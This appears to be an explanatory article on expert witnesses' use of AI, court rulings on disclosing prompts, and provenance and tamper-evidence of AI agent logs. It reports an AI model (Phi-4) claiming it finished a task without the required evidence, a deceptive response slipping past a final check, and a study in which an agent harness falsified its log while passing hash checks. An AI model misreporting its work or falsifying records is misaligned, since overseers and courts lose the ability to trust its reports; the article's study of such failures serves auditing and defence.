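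The plaintiffs' lawyers had no reason to ask about ChatGPT until one of them found a five-page "citation overlay" that looked AI-generated. According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report*, Autenrieth's deposition then stopped for three hours while he gathered his logs, and he returned with 350 pages. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, quotes his request for "an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M". He asked for the report to "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion". Irish Legal News adds that he also wanted it to show how his background suited him to give that opinion. In another exchange, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

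The signed report would not have shown any of this, though some of it could have an innocent explanation. The question about the pictures suggests that Autenrieth didn't recognise equipment he was paid to assess, but he may have been testing the tool. An engineer who had already studied the evidence and cleared 3M might also ask for help in writing up that conclusion. The innocent explanation is hard to accept because large parts of the report were identical to ChatGPT's first output. The plaintiffs put ChatGPT's share at more than 80%, according to CBS News (which gives his first name as Jason). On the witness stand, Autenrieth admitted that ChatGPT had produced most of the report but stood by his credentials.

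3M tried to disqualify its own expert, and the plaintiffs called him instead. *AI prompts in discovery*, an Australian opinion piece in The Point (2026), says people have always suspected that commissioned reports reach the answer the client paid for, but could rarely prove it.

### What the jury decided

Several juries have heard claims against 3M over the explosion, and they disagreed.

| Verdict | Plaintiffs | Result |
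|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Five victims | $37.9 million, in a trial of 3M and another company |
| November 2025 | Seven victims | $118 million, with 3M 49% responsible |
| 7 May 2026 | Six business owners | 3M cleared |
| 10 August 2026 | 24 survivors | $61.5 million, with 3M 30% responsible |

Autenrieth's prompts were revealed in the August 2026 case. The figures for that case come from *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Arnold & Itkin. Casady's *Jury Finds 3M Partially Responsible for Fatal 2020 Explosion, Awards $62.3M* (2026) gives a slightly higher award and counts 30 plaintiffs. Before they agreed, the jurors sent the judge four notes saying that they were deadlocked 9–3, one vote short of the ten that a Texas civil verdict normally needs.

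Nobody can isolate the log's effect on the verdicts, because the plaintiffs and evidence differed between trials. The jury in November 2025 gave 3M a larger share of the blame. Casady (2026), in *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial*, reports that the jury in May 2026 took less than five hours to decide unanimously that only Watson had been negligent, which was the answer Autenrieth had asked ChatGPT to support. The log was good evidence of how Autenrieth formed his opinion, but much weaker evidence of whether 3M was at fault.

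### Is a prompt a draft, a communication or data?

The Texas case was in a state court. In US federal courts, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a testifying expert must disclose. The expert's report must give "the basis and reasons" for each opinion, and "the facts or data considered" in forming it. "Considered" covers more than what the expert relied on, so it includes a figure that she looked at and rejected.

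Since 2010, the same rule has protected drafts of the report in any form. It also protects communications between the expert and the lawyers who hired her, with three exceptions: her pay, facts or data the lawyers supplied and she considered, and assumptions they supplied and she relied on. An opponent can sometimes overcome these protections by showing a substantial need for the material.

The rule-makers added the protections because, under full disclosure, lawyers hired one set of experts for advice and another to testify, and the testifying experts avoided writing things down. Requiring experts to disclose every chat would probably bring back some of that behaviour.

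Rule 26 doesn't mention prompts, and one chat log can contain several kinds of material. Consider the expert from the earlier damages example, who asked an AI tool for comparable companies:

- She pastes in a paragraph of her report and asks for a clearer version. The new paragraph is a draft, and the request is so closely tied to it that a judge would probably protect both.
- Her client's lawyer emails her a suggested prompt. The email is a communication with counsel. Her chat with the tool is not, because the tool isn't her client's lawyer.
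- The tool returns six companies and their profits. These are data she considered, including any company she then rejected.
- She tells the tool to choose companies with yearly sales below $200 million. This is an instruction, which Rule 26 doesn't list as a category. But it determines which companies she sees, so it looks like part of the basis for her opinion.

A request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault" is harder to classify. An engineer who has already done the analysis and wants help with the prose can plausibly call it a drafting instruction. But if the chatbot supplies the analysis, the request is the closest thing the report has to a method. A judge might have to read the surrounding conversation to tell which it was. Federal protection for drafts could therefore hide a prompt like the one that embarrassed Autenrieth, at least until an opponent gave the judge a reason to look.

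### The prompts nobody saved

The leading federal ruling concerns a prompt used to select evidence. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert, the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, had to find relevant material in a large collection of documents from the companies. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used GPT-4o to narrow the collection down, and Oreskes testified that she had used AI "as a sieve".

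Shell asked for the prompts. Kaurov declared that he had used prompts interactively and had not kept a complete log of them or of the model's answers, according to The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026). In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose the team's prompts or queries because the way Oreskes narrowed the documents was, he reasoned, part of her methodology. The two sides had agreed in 2024 to limit discovery of experts' notes and drafts, but he held that the agreement, which didn't mention AI, was not "quite clear" enough to cover prompts.

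Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) sets out CLF's several objections. Its best argument was that an expert must disclose the facts or data she considered, and that Farrish had applied a broader test of relevance. Shell replied that there should be no "special, unwritten discovery rules" for AI (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay*, 2026).

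In November, District Judge Vernon Oliver rejected all of CLF's objections. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), he also added a second reason: prompts used to select which documents an expert reviews are part of "the basis" for her opinions. This wording fits the problem better than "facts or data considered" because Oreskes couldn't have considered a document that the model filtered out before she saw it. A rule limited to what she considered would therefore miss the filter's main effect.

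Suppose a company hands over 50,000 documents and an expert wants to know what the company understood about climate risk. She could prompt an AI tool for documents that discuss the risk, or for documents showing that the company knew of it. Suppose each prompt returns 800 documents and she reads them all carefully. The second prompt may have excluded memos in which the company's scientists expressed doubt, so her conclusion could be slanted without her knowing it, even if she read the documents fairly. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* describes prompts as a map of how the expert built her "universe of evidence".

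CLF has a decent argument for withholding the prompts, since Shell knows its own documents and can confront Oreskes with any she missed. Mayer Brown also compares the prompts to keyword searches, or to messages between an expert and her research assistant, and considers the precedent for Farrish's order thin. But Oreskes's report had already disclosed some search terms and how often they occurred, so withholding the prompts is odd. Keyword searches are also easier to check, because anyone can run the same word through the same documents and get the same list, whereas a prompt's results depend on the model and may vary between runs.

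CLF must comply by 18 December 2026, but much of what Shell wants may no longer exist. CLF told Shell in 2025 that nobody had saved the team's experimental prompts, and it objected that Farrish was ordering it to produce material that did not exist (E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*). According to Dechert, Farrish's order lets CLF swear that it has nothing more to disclose, but CLF risks sanctions if that proves untrue.

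### Are conversations with a chatbot privileged?

Federal judges have reached different results on whether attorney–client privilege or work-product protection covers AI chats, mostly in cases about the parties' own chats. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representatives prepare for litigation.

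In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a fraud defendant used Claude to write about his possible defences and then sent the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied. Claude is not a lawyer, the provider's terms gave the defendant no good reason to expect confidentiality, and his lawyers hadn't asked him to do the work.

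*Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026) reached the opposite result. A woman representing herself in a Michigan employment lawsuit used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The magistrate judge refused to make her hand over the chats, treating ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person to whom she had revealed her thoughts. Work-product protection usually survives unless the material reaches an opponent or is likely to, so she did not lose that protection by typing her material into a chatbot. In *Morgan v. V2X* (2026), a Colorado magistrate judge also protected the work of a man representing himself, but made him name the tool he had used with confidential documents.

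Minerva26 attributes the different rulings to "who is at the keyboard, and why". Heppner had lawyers who hadn't requested the work, while Warner was in effect her own lawyer. That explains much of the difference, but not all. Heppner's case was criminal, so the civil rule on work product did not apply. That rule covers documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative", even if no lawyer asked for them, so another judge could easily protect a similar chat in a civil case. The judges also disagreed about what a user gives up by sending text to an AI company.

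Neither line of cases gives a testifying expert much protection, because she isn't asking the chatbot for legal advice and Rule 26 requires her to explain the basis for her opinions even though she prepared them for litigation. Lawyers' own prompts have more protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California protected unused prompts because lawyers had written them and they could reveal the lawyers' thinking. Farrish's order left open whether lawyers' prompts are protected.

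Experts who advise a party but never testify have the strongest protection, and opponents can obtain their work only in exceptional circumstances. A party could therefore have an adviser run an analysis forty times and then give the testifying expert the version that worked best. The testifying expert would have to disclose the prompt she ran and the data she considered, but if nobody told her about the other 39 runs, they wouldn't appear in her log, even if it were complete and honest.

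### Permission beforehand or disclosure in the report

Discovery works only when an opponent knows what to ask for, and in the 3M case that depended on somebody noticing the citation overlay. Some courts have tried to avoid this problem by requiring experts to disclose their AI use before anyone asks.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales's Practice Note SC Gen 23, which took effect on 3 February 2025, bars experts from using generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report's content without a judge's prior permission. To apply, the expert must name the program and explain its intended use and expected benefit. If the judge agrees, she must identify in the report the parts that relied on AI and the version used. She must also keep records and attach an account of how she used the program, such as her prompts and settings.

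Autenrieth would have struggled to get permission for his request. An honest expert would also know from the start that she has to save her prompts, whereas Kaurov had no rule about AI to follow. But the note applies to the content of the report, and it is debatable whether filtering documents counts as preparing content. The rule might not cover Oreskes's document filtering, even though it would cover a chatbot rewriting two paragraphs of background. Applying for permission also costs money and may reveal an expert's approach before she has settled on it, so some experts will avoid useful tools, and others may use them without asking.

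England has moved towards requiring experts to disclose their use of AI, but not to get permission for it. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, published its working group's proposal that experts should identify and explain any AI they had used for more than administrative tasks such as transcription. Such a rule would cover Oreskes's search. Experts would not necessarily have to disclose their prompts, since they could explain that they had used AI to find documents without saying what they had told it to find.

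English experts already have to state the substance of all material instructions they received, written or oral. If 3M's lawyers had told an English expert to find the company 0% at fault, he would have had to disclose that in his report. The rule doesn't cover instructions an expert gives to a machine, as Autenrieth did, but extending it to them would be a small change. A judge can order disclosure of the underlying documents if there are reasonable grounds to think the expert's statement is inaccurate or incomplete, and the same test would suit chat logs. Most logs would stay private, but an expert who described a slanted request as neutral would risk having to produce the log.

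The disclosure duty that *Matter of Weber* placed on New York lawyers gives an opponent reason to ask questions, but disclosure comes too late to help an expert who has already lost the prompts, as the expert in that case had.

### The case against keeping everything

Confidentiality is the most immediate problem, because an expert's chats may contain trade secrets or medical records. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled on 2 December 2026 that Alan Tillman, a Kansas defendant representing himself, had broken a protective order, which limits what people may do with the other side's confidential files. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Tillman had given OpenAI's Codex program access to a folder of Airbnb's documents. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, but Wieland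 held that giving Codex access was enough. Tillman had not certified in writing beforehand, as the order required, that the tool met the order's conditions on deletion, access and security.

An expert could therefore face one order that requires confidential material to be deleted from an AI tool and another that requires her to produce her log. She can usually obey both by having the AI company delete its copy and keeping her own in the case file, under the same restrictions as the confidential documents. She has to arrange this before she starts, because she may not be able to export the chat after the company deletes it.

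Privilege is easier to manage. An expert's log may include her lawyers' assumptions and worries about the case, and she can't always separate these from her analysis a year later. She can avoid this by using separate workspaces for analysis and discussions with counsel. If the two get mixed, the lawyers can black out the protected passages, or a judge can read the disputed pages privately, as judges already do with emails.

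Mayer Brown warns of broad demands for prompt histories, repeated refinements and system instructions. For chats, the burden of meeting these demands seems bearable. At two minutes a page, a lawyer could read 350 pages in under 12 hours, which would cost about $5,500 at Autenrieth's rate. A text search for "fault" takes seconds. An agent that works for days produces far more text. Saving a log costs almost nothing, though, and valuers and auditors already keep files for years that nobody may ever ask to see. Most of the expense comes from reviewing the log for disclosure, so an expert can keep all of it and hand over only the parts where the AI selected evidence, did calculations or supplied reasons.

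The harder objection is that disclosure rewards people who keep no records. Autenrieth's saved chats humiliated him, whereas Kaurov kept no complete log, and CLF may be able to satisfy the judge by swearing that it has nothing more. An expert comparing the two cases might turn off her chat history.

Best Law Firms' *Are Your Expert's AI Prompts Discoverable?* warns that if AI records are lost, a judge may exclude the expert or give the jury an instruction that hurts the expert's side. Federal judges can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if someone meant to keep them from the other side, so that instruction is less likely if the loss was careless. Exclusion doesn't require bad intent. A party that leaves out something an expert report must contain generally can't use that information or that witness, unless it had a good excuse or the omission did no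 harm. Oliver's ruling could therefore matter more than Farrish's, because it places some prompts within the report's required contents, though judges elsewhere don't have to follow one trial judge's decision.

A US Justice Department memo of 3 December 2026 tells prosecutors to assess whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people told an AI system to do and what it did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, writes that the memo singles out zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI provider does not store prompts and outputs. Companies may have to justify that choice. The memo does not address experts or create a duty to keep records, but a firm that chose zero retention to protect client data now has a reason to keep its own copy of prompts and outputs.

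No retention rule can stop an expert from asking a chatbot on her own phone and typing the answer into her report. But if she were asked about it under oath, she would have to admit it or lie, and a lie could do her much more harm than an awkward prompt. Mayer Brown recommends that lawyers settle permitted tools and record-keeping in the expert's contract, and check her AI use before they serve the report. The check gives the side that hired her a chance to find any problem first, a chance 3M apparently missed. Mayer Brown also suggests that the two sides agree at the start of a case whether prompts are open to discovery at all. This can reduce openness, because if both sides have experts who use AI, both may prefer to keep the logs private.

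Disclosure can also discourage honest experts from testing their opinions. A careful expert might want to ask a chatbot for the strongest objections to her opinion, or try a theory she expects to reject. If the opposing side can read those chats aloud to a jury, she may stop asking, and her opinion will be worse. The same concern led the rule-makers to protect drafts in 2010. It is a good reason to limit disclosure but a poor reason to delete anything, because if she keeps the whole log, a judge can still separate her criticism of her own work from the prompts that produced it if a dispute arises.

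## What must an AI agent record so that a claim can be traced to its evidence?

Even if an expert keeps every prompt and hands over the whole log, the other side still has to work out which entries support which claims if the log doesn't link them.

Suppose a bicycle lamp company sues a supplier whose faulty batteries led customers to cancel orders. The company's expert asks an AI agent to estimate the lost profits. The agent reports $420,000, based on 12,000 cancelled lamps at a profit margin of $35 each. The agent's complete log has 400 entries. In entry 52, the agent opens the company's cost sheet, which gives the $35 margin. In entry 53, it opens a trade survey, which gives an average margin of $29. In entry 210, it runs a program that multiplies 12,000 by 35, and in entry 388, it writes the report.

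A reader can guess that the $35 came from the cost sheet, because the numbers match, but will have a harder time telling why the agent preferred the cost sheet to the survey. If the report also says that demand for the lamps was stable, and the agent had opened thirty documents by then, the reader may have to search all thirty for the basis of that claim.

### A vocabulary for provenance

The standard way to describe such links is older than AI agents. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a model called PROV with three basic types:

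- An entity is a thing, such as a document, a dataset or a chart.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software with some responsibility for an activity.

In the lamp case, the order book and the cost sheet are entities. The calculation is an activity that used both and produced a new entity, the $420,000 figure. The AI agent carried out the calculation, and PROV can also record that the agent acted on behalf of the expert.

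W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) works through a similar problem. A blogger sees what looks like an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She follows the links back through the steps that produced the chart and finds nothing wrong. She then checks the government dataset behind the chart, which lacks data for one zip code. The agency issues a revised dataset, and the chart's maker draws a new chart from it. The record keeps and links both versions of the dataset and the chart, so a reader can tell which data each chart came from.

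In PROV, when an activity uses several things, its result may not derive from all of them. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), the formal definition of the model, gives the example of an artist who mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas. The artist used the paint while making the picture, but the picture does not derive from it. The trade survey may be like that paint. PROV has a link for derivation, but whoever makes the record decides when to apply it. PROV also allows incomplete records, so an expert's file could follow it and never mention the $29.

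*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to AI agents. In this version, each use of a tool and each call to an AI model is an activity. The record of an AI model call includes the prompt, the response, and the AI model's name, provider and settings. These records are in the same graph as the ordinary data, so a user can trace a result back through the prompt to the data that went into it.

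The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An AI agent compares simulated results and decides how to print the next layer, and each decision influences the next. If the agent makes a bad decision on layer 2, the user can trace it back to find the cause and forward to find the later layers it affected. An expert also needs forward tracing to find every statement that relies on a bad figure.

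The evaluation was preliminary. Souza and colleagues showed how the graph could answer five queries about a workflow that imitated the printer's, which they used because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. They did not measure how often the answers were right or whether anyone found errors faster. One query is meant to find the reasoning behind a decision, but it retrieves the model's response, and the reasons stated in that response may not be what produced the answer.

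### What software can record and what someone must judge

Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works on tracing AI agents and proposed sorting links by how they were made. The software that runs the agent can record some links during the run, such as a program reading the cost sheet. A person or another model infers others afterwards, by comparing documents or running tests. The agent itself declares still others, for example by adding a footnote that cites the cost sheet. Declared links are the weakest, because an agent can cite a source that does not support its claim.

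The scheme also separates several relations that a log tends to blur together.

| Relation | In the lamp case | How someone can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The agent opened the survey after the cost sheet | Timestamps |
| Use | The program read the cost sheet | The software records it |
| Derivation | The report's $35 came from the cost sheet | Someone compares the two, or the agent declares it |
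| Dependence | Without the survey, the agent would have acted differently | Someone reruns the work without the survey |
| Support | The cost sheet gives good reason to accept $35 | A person or model reads both and judges |

Wang and colleagues leave sequence out of their list of links because one step can follow another without depending on it. PROV has no link for support because it records how things were produced and does not compare their content.

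Whether a source supports a claim doesn't depend on what the agent did. The cost sheet either supports the $35 figure or doesn't, even if the agent never opened it. A reviewer has to decide how strong the support must be, preferably before looking at the evidence, and then read the source and the claim. More detailed logging can't replace that judgment. Wang and colleagues therefore advise people who build auditable agents to log each step rather than each fragment of text, and to put the effort they save into replays and clear rules for judging support.

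That advice suits professional work, where a reviewer rarely cares how the model chose each word. But the scheme is still largely a proposal. None of the benchmarks in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain from the agent's first input to its final claim, so there is little evidence on how well any system records that chain.

### How LEDGER builds its graph

LEDGER, Kim and colleagues' system for linking claims to evidence, runs alongside an ordinary AI agent and builds its graph in five steps.

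1. It captures the session. The agent software sends a signal when the session starts, when the user enters a prompt, before and after a tool runs, when the agent asks for permission, and when it stops. LEDGER saves these signals and copies the transcript.
2. A conventional program sorts the transcript into messages, tool calls, results and other records. Each record points back to the original transcript, and the program flags lines it does not recognise instead of dropping them.
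3. A second AI, the tracer, groups the records into "evidence nodes". A command and its output form one node, for example. Files, tables and charts get nodes of their own.
4. The tracer groups these nodes into phases of work: setting the context, planning, inspecting, executing, validating and making a claim.
5. The tracer adds links of six types. A requirement *frames* later work. A step *uses* or *produces* a file. A result *informs* a later step, is *checked by* a test, or *supports* a claim.

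A reviewer of the lamp report could start at the $420,000 figure, follow a *supports* link to the program's output, and go from there to the program and the two files it used. If the cost sheet's margin has no *checked by* link, the reviewer knows to ask whether anyone compared it with the company's invoices.

The first two steps give the same result each time, but the other three depend on the tracer's interpretation. A *supports* link is therefore an AI's interpretation, and AI models are often wrong about whether a source supports a claim. LEDGER lets the reviewer open the original records behind each node, but this helps only if the reviewer opens them.

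Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions with the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5. In the first, Codex had to clean hourly air-quality readings and describe the typical daily pattern. Its first script crashed because an optional software package was not installed. The graph connected the crash to the repair, the successful second run, and the tables and chart behind the final report. It also showed the table of missing values beside the results, so a reviewer could judge whether there was enough data.

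In the second session, Codex added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The function finds the shortest route that visits certain points in a given order. The first version passed its tests. Codex then checked how the library handles points that don't exist, added a safeguard and wrote another test. Its final message reported one passing run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. That detail would also be useful in an expert's report, where "I checked the figures" could mean that someone compared every figure with its source or only redid the addition.

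These sessions show that LEDGER can build a usable graph, but not that reviewers catch more errors with it. Kim and colleagues chose both tasks and judged the graphs themselves. They did not plant errors, count wrong or missing links, or compare the graph with an ordinary log. They acknowledge that the inferred parts can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", and suggest rebuilding one session's graph several times to see whether the links stay the same.

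Missing links could be a bigger problem than wrong ones. A reviewer who follows a wrong link will probably notice that the source has nothing to do with the claim. If the link to a source is missing, the reviewer may assume that the claim doesn't depend on that source.

### Which authority, what proof, what changed

An agent can reach the right answer and still leave a poor account of how it got there. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, divides a good account into three parts:

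- Decision provenance identifies the facts and authorities that governed a decision, as opposed to those the agent merely found. For the lamps, it would show that the agent relied on the cost sheet and not the trade survey.
- Execution provenance ties each task to independent evidence that someone or something completed it. If the agent says it compared the cancelled orders with customers' emails, there should be a saved comparison.
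- Change provenance shows which later work relies on a fact or rule that has since changed.

Salas built a program called MATRIX that keeps these records while a language model does the work. One experiment tested decision provenance on five invented policy cases, each run three times. An ordinary search-and-answer system chose the right action in all 15 runs, but in six it cited documents with no authority over the decision, such as a research note. The best version of MATRIX made no such mistakes but used more model calls.

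In the completion experiment, a small model, Phi-4, drew up and reviewed a six-task plan for a company taking on a new supplier. The model then reported that it had completed all six tasks, but its claim about a data-processing agreement lacked the required evidence. Without MATRIX, the system accepted this claim and closed the case in all three runs. MATRIX compared each claim with the evidence required for that task and kept the case open every time. In a second version, MATRIX specified the missing evidence and allowed one retry. It checked the new evidence, closed the case in all three runs, and kept the failed attempt on record.

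The difference between three out of three and zero out of three is less impressive than it looks, because the system without MATRIX had no step that could check the evidence and was bound to accept the false claim. All three runs also repeat a single invented case. The useful finding is that the model's plan was correct after its self-review, but the model still claimed to have finished work that it had not. An expert who asks an agent to "double-check everything" should therefore ask to see the evidence of each check.

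MATRIX can also reliably enforce a bad rule. In another test, its rules for deciding whether a set of documents was complete rejected all 23 incomplete sets but also all seven complete ones, the same result as a program that rejects everything. In a later test of a different part of the software, two of three deceptive cases got through because a revised response bypassed the final check.

### When the margin changes

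Suppose the lamp company's bookkeeper discovers that the cost sheet left out $4 of packaging per lamp. The margin is $31, not $35, so the lost profits are 12,000 × $31 = $372,000, $48,000 less than before. The expert then has to find everything else in the report that depends on the margin.

| Statement in the report | Depends on the margin? | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Customers cancelled orders for 12,000 lamps | No | Unchanged |
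| The company earned $35 per lamp | Yes | $31 |
| Lost profits were $420,000 | Yes | $372,000 |
| If only 9,000 cancellations were due to the batteries, the loss was $315,000 | Yes | $279,000 |
| The lost profits would have repaid the company's $400,000 bank loan | Yes | No longer true |

In a complete graph, the expert marks the old cost sheet as replaced and follows the links forward to the last four statements, but not the first. The old sheet stays in the record as an earlier version, so the supplier's lawyers can see what changed and when.

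With a plain log, the expert has to find these statements herself. She can find the second by searching the report for "$35" and the third by searching for "420,000". The fourth contains neither number, so she has to notice that someone multiplied 9,000 by the old margin. The last is the easiest to miss because it contains only the size of the loan, which has not changed. The problem is obvious in a table of five statements, but in an 80-page report the false sentence about the loan could easily go uncorrected.

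She could instead have the agent redo the whole report with the new margin, but that may change parts that were fine. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) compared agents that revise a policy memo from their accumulated context with a system that reruns only the steps affected by a change. When unrelated material changed, the system left the memo exactly as it was in every run, while the agents rewrote it and often brought in the unrelated material. When an intermediate document changed, the agents and the system all got the new requirement into the final memo, but only the system kept all the supporting documents consistent with it. An expert who relies on an agent's revision could therefore have the right figure on page one and the old margin in an appendix.

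Their system gives each step an identifying code, which it calculates as

k = h(s, x, k₁, k₂, …)

where s is the description of the step, x is its inputs, k₁, k₂ and so on are the codes of the steps it directly relies on, and h is a function that turns all of these into one code. When the margin changes, the code for the calculation changes, and so do the codes for everything that relies on it. The code for the count of cancelled orders stays the same, so the system reuses that result.

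Salas found a similar reduction in work when a privacy rule changed. MATRIX redid one task in each of three runs, while a system without links redid all six each time. Both systems ended up with up-to-date results. Salas had declared the links in advance, so the experiment does not show that software can find them.

To produce the table above, the agent also has to record each claim separately, with links to the figures behind it. If it writes the whole report in one step, the system records only that the report depends on the cost sheet. It would then flag all 80 pages, which is little better than a plain log. Even with separate claims, the graph does not show whether $31 is correct, and if the bookkeeper has made a mistake, the links will help spread it through the report.

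### Can someone repeat the work?

A reviewer may also want reperformance, which for an agent usually means running it again. The expert then has to save everything that could affect the result. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) lists the case, the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the software that interprets the model's output, the stopping rule, and the state of the environment. For the lamp report, that includes the agent's code, the versions of any software it relied on, and copies of the exact cost sheet and order book it read, because the company may later update the original files. The record should show both the settings the user requested and the ones the software sent to the provider, because they can differ.

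There are two ways to repeat the run. In a live rerun, the agent uses its tools again, so a different answer could come from the model or from a website that has changed. In a controlled replay, the agent gets the saved tool responses, which isolates the model's behaviour. But if the agent makes a new request, such as searching for "bicycle light margins" instead of "bicycle lamp margins", there is no saved response, and someone has to decide what the replay should return. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) avoids this problem by using ten simulated tools that always give the same output for the same input. A professional who relies on real databases would find that harder to arrange.

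A hosted model may give different outputs for the same input even at a temperature of zero, and some leading models may not accept a temperature setting, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026). The paper's replay system saves each model output and reports how often a repeat takes the same action, but it doesn't guarantee an exact match. A model on a local computer did repeat its output exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, the number that starts its random choices.

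*MemCode* (2026) put the same 1,540 questions to a system running GPT-4o-mini six times, with the temperature at zero. The number of correct answers varied by only 13, or 0.84 percentage points, but changes in individual answers partly cancelled out. Between the second and third runs, the total rose by 11, while accuracy on one type of question fell from 64.9% to 62.8%. An expert's conclusion is more like a single answer than an average, so it may vary more than the totals suggest.

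*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) is more optimistic, calling model output "nearly deterministic". It cites research in which more than 98% of the text fragments matched with fixed sampling settings, and other work in which output repeated exactly on fixed hardware. In its own experiment, agents that wrote code repeated it exactly, while agents that wrote prose varied the wording. Different wording is usually harmless in a report, but a small difference can matter a great deal if it changes which source the agent opens.

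If the expert saved the program from entry 210, anyone can check the arithmetic by running it on the saved figures and getting $420,000. A reviewer can check the other recorded steps by opening the cost sheet, finding the $35 and comparing it with the report. Neither check requires running the model again, so both still work after the provider retires it.

A repeat run helps more with the agent's choices. Suppose the reviewer runs the agent 20 times on the original files, and it uses the cost sheet's $35 in 14 runs and the survey's $29 in six, which gives a loss of $348,000. The agent's choice of source was fairly unstable, so the expert needs to explain why the cost sheet is better. She may have an excellent reason, since the sheet describes this company rather than an average one. The record of the original run might show that the agent opened both documents, but not how easily it could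 have chosen the survey.

If all 20 runs give $420,000, that is still no evidence that the margin is right, because they all read the same faulty cost sheet. The two methods catch different errors:

| Error | Checking the recorded steps | Running the agent again |
|---|---|---|
| The cost sheet leaves out packaging | Found only if someone compares it with invoices or other records | Probably repeated |
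| The report gives a figure that no step calculated | Found by tracing the figure back | May give a different figure, without showing which is right |
| The agent's choice of source was unstable | Usually missed | Likely to show up over enough runs |
| The prompt favoured the client | Visible if the prompt is in the record | Repeated, unless the reviewer also tries neutral wording |

It usually makes sense to check the recorded steps first, because that takes less work and the result doesn't depend on a model that may have changed. Repeat runs are worthwhile when the conclusion depends on a choice the agent made, such as which margin to use. One different answer doesn't prove the original wrong, and neither did the small differences between Copilot's answers in *Matter of Weber*. Both methods assume that the saved record is genuine, which the reviewer can't establish by following its links.

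## When can an AI agent's own record be trusted?

A reviewer who traces the lamp company's $35 margin to a log entry still has to trust that nobody changed the entry afterwards. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Engineers have good ways to detect later changes, but it is much harder to show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that no entries are missing.

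### Detecting later changes

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the previous code, so a change to one entry also affects the later codes.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so the table uses a simplified version on three entries from the lamp log. Each code is seven times the previous code plus the number in the entry, keeping only the last two digits. The first calculation uses 0 as the previous code. Someone then changes the survey's margin from $29 to $34 to make the agent's choice of $35 look harmless.

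| Entry | Original number | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin in the cost sheet | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Margin in the trade survey | 29 | 7 × 35 + 29 = 274, so 74 | 7 × 35 + 34 = 279, so 79 |
| Lost profits, in thousands | 420 | 7 × 74 + 420 = 938, so 38 | 7 × 79 + 420 = 973, so 73 |

If the forger leaves the old codes in the log, anyone who recalculates them gets 79 where the log has 74. A more careful forger replaces the codes too. The log is then perfectly consistent, and the change is detectable only if someone else kept the original final code, 38. (The toy version is also easy to fool, since changing 29 to 129 still gives 74. Cryptographers consider it infeasible to find two files with the same code under a modern hash such as SHA-256.)

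Hashes are usually combined with other protections. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) lists what each one supports, the assumptions it depends on, and the questions it leaves open.

| Protection | What it can show | What has to be true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The saved record matches the original code | Someone has kept the original code safe | Whether the record is true or complete |
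| Digital signature | Someone with a particular secret key signed the record | Only the named person or system had the key | Whether the signer was honest or had authority |
| Sequence numbers | The claimed order of entries, and any missing number | The numbering is under proper control | Events that never received a number |
| External timestamp | The record existed by a certain time | The outside service is reliable | When the event itself took place |

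An external timestamp can expose even a careful forger. If the expert sends the log's final code to a timestamp service every evening, she can't rewrite Tuesday's entries on Friday without detection. The service receives only the code, so she doesn't have to reveal any client documents. Mark Lehnert, the expert on the splitting maul, could have used the same method to show that his draft existed before he opened ChatGPT.

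Few agent systems protect their logs against tampering. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades logs on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveys have any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Wang and colleagues also found in their survey of agent tracing that such protection is rarely reported.

### A sealed log can still be false

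The program that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made it falsify its log during the run. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check because aider had calculated the hashes from the falsified versions.

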